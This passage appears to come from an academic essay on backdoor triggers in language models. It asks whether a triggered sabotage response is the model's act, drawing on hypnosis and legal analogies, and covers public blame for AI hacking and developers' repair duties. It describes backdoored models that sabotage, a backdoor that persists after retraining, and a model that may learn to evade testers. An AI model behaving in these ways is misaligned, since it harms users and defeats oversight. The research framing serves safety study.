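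The result in the first row would remove one reason to believe that the trigger compels the model, but would not prove that the trigger and the instruction work the same way. Orne and Evans's comparison had the same limitation. Hypnosis researchers had looked for a result like the one in the last row and, according to Orne, had not found it. Even that result would not establish automatism, because a trigger could produce it either by bypassing the model's restraint or by activating a hidden aim.

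Repeating the test with a reason against sabotage would help to separate these possibilities. If mentioning hospital records reduced the triggered rate from 90 to 30 per cent, the response would look more like conduct than a reflex. If the rate fell only to 88 per cent, the response might be automatic, but it might also come from a villain who does not care about patients. The researchers should therefore add a reason that would matter to a villain, such as the warning about the automatic checker, because a villain would try to avoid detection, while a reflex would not change.

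The control is informative only for behaviour that the model normally refuses, because almost any assistant will write gibberish or French on request. Orne and Evans used acid and a venomous snake for the same reason.

### Blame and safety

People assign blame without first deciding whether a machine can act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame.

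When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. In another experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the AI 62 and the user 82 for causing the losses. Their blame ratings were further apart, at 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

A planted trigger resembles the order to hack because its author chooses the harm in advance, so people would probably put most of the blame on the author, although the experiments did not test this. Participants seemed to hold humans to a stricter standard than AIs. When the AI gave the order and a human did the hacking, they rated the human 83 and the AI 57 for causing the losses.

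Another experiment divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Participants then rated the user, who had asked only for money, at 25 for causing the losses, compared with 51 when the scenario described a single AI, although the user had done the same thing in both. Describing a model as containing "another character" might likewise reduce the blame people assign to users or developers, without changing what they did.

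The public may also want to punish the AI itself, as *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) discusses. Under a standard definition from H. L. A. Hart, punishment must involve pain or something else normally considered unpleasant, so reprogramming an AI may not count. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court might convict an AI without punishing it. They also note that reprogramming a system would harm its innocent owner less than destroying it would.

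A developer can repair a model without first convicting it. The criminal law distinguishes an acquittal from the special verdict partly because detaining an innocent person needs a strong justification. Retraining or withdrawing a model needs much less justification, at least if the model has no interests of its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. Testers can therefore record that an output broke a rule without deciding whether the output was an act.

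The four answers still have different consequences for a developer who discovers a harmful trigger:

- *No action of the model.* Testers should look for other triggers, because ordinary conversations may not reveal them. Removing the backdoor would be enough if they could confirm that it had gone. Until then the developer might reasonably say that the model has good values, but not that it is safe.
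- *A choice that shows its values.* Removing one response would not be enough, because the same aim might appear in other tasks. It would be false to call the model aligned, even if users never came across the trigger.
- *Another character or the whole system.* Testers should find out what else brings out the character, as fishing did for the model trained on poisonous recipes. A repair should weaken the character as well as its link to one cue. A claim that the assistant is aligned would not cover everything users might meet. If the system includes people, testers should also check who supplied the training data and who could have changed the weights.
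- *No output is an action.* "Aligned" can then describe only how reliably a system behaves and how well people control it. Keshet takes a similar view of alignment, as a way to constrain and guide models. Testing and withdrawal would follow the same principles as for any other dangerous machine.

Whether the response was a defect or came from an aim matters most after a repair that seems to have worked. If it was only a defect, the developer could put the model back into service once tests showed it was gone. The same tests would be less reassuring if the response came from an aim, because the model might have learned to avoid the behaviour that testers look for. Either conclusion is risky with current methods, since the backdoor in one Llama model came back after training that had seemed to remove it.

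The burden of proof should also differ from that in a criminal trial. Prosecutors have to disprove sane automatism because a wrongful conviction is a serious injustice. A developer who wrongly withdraws a model loses money and deprives users of a useful service, but one who wrongly releases it may expose very many people to the same fault. It therefore makes sense to require the developer to show that the repair worked.
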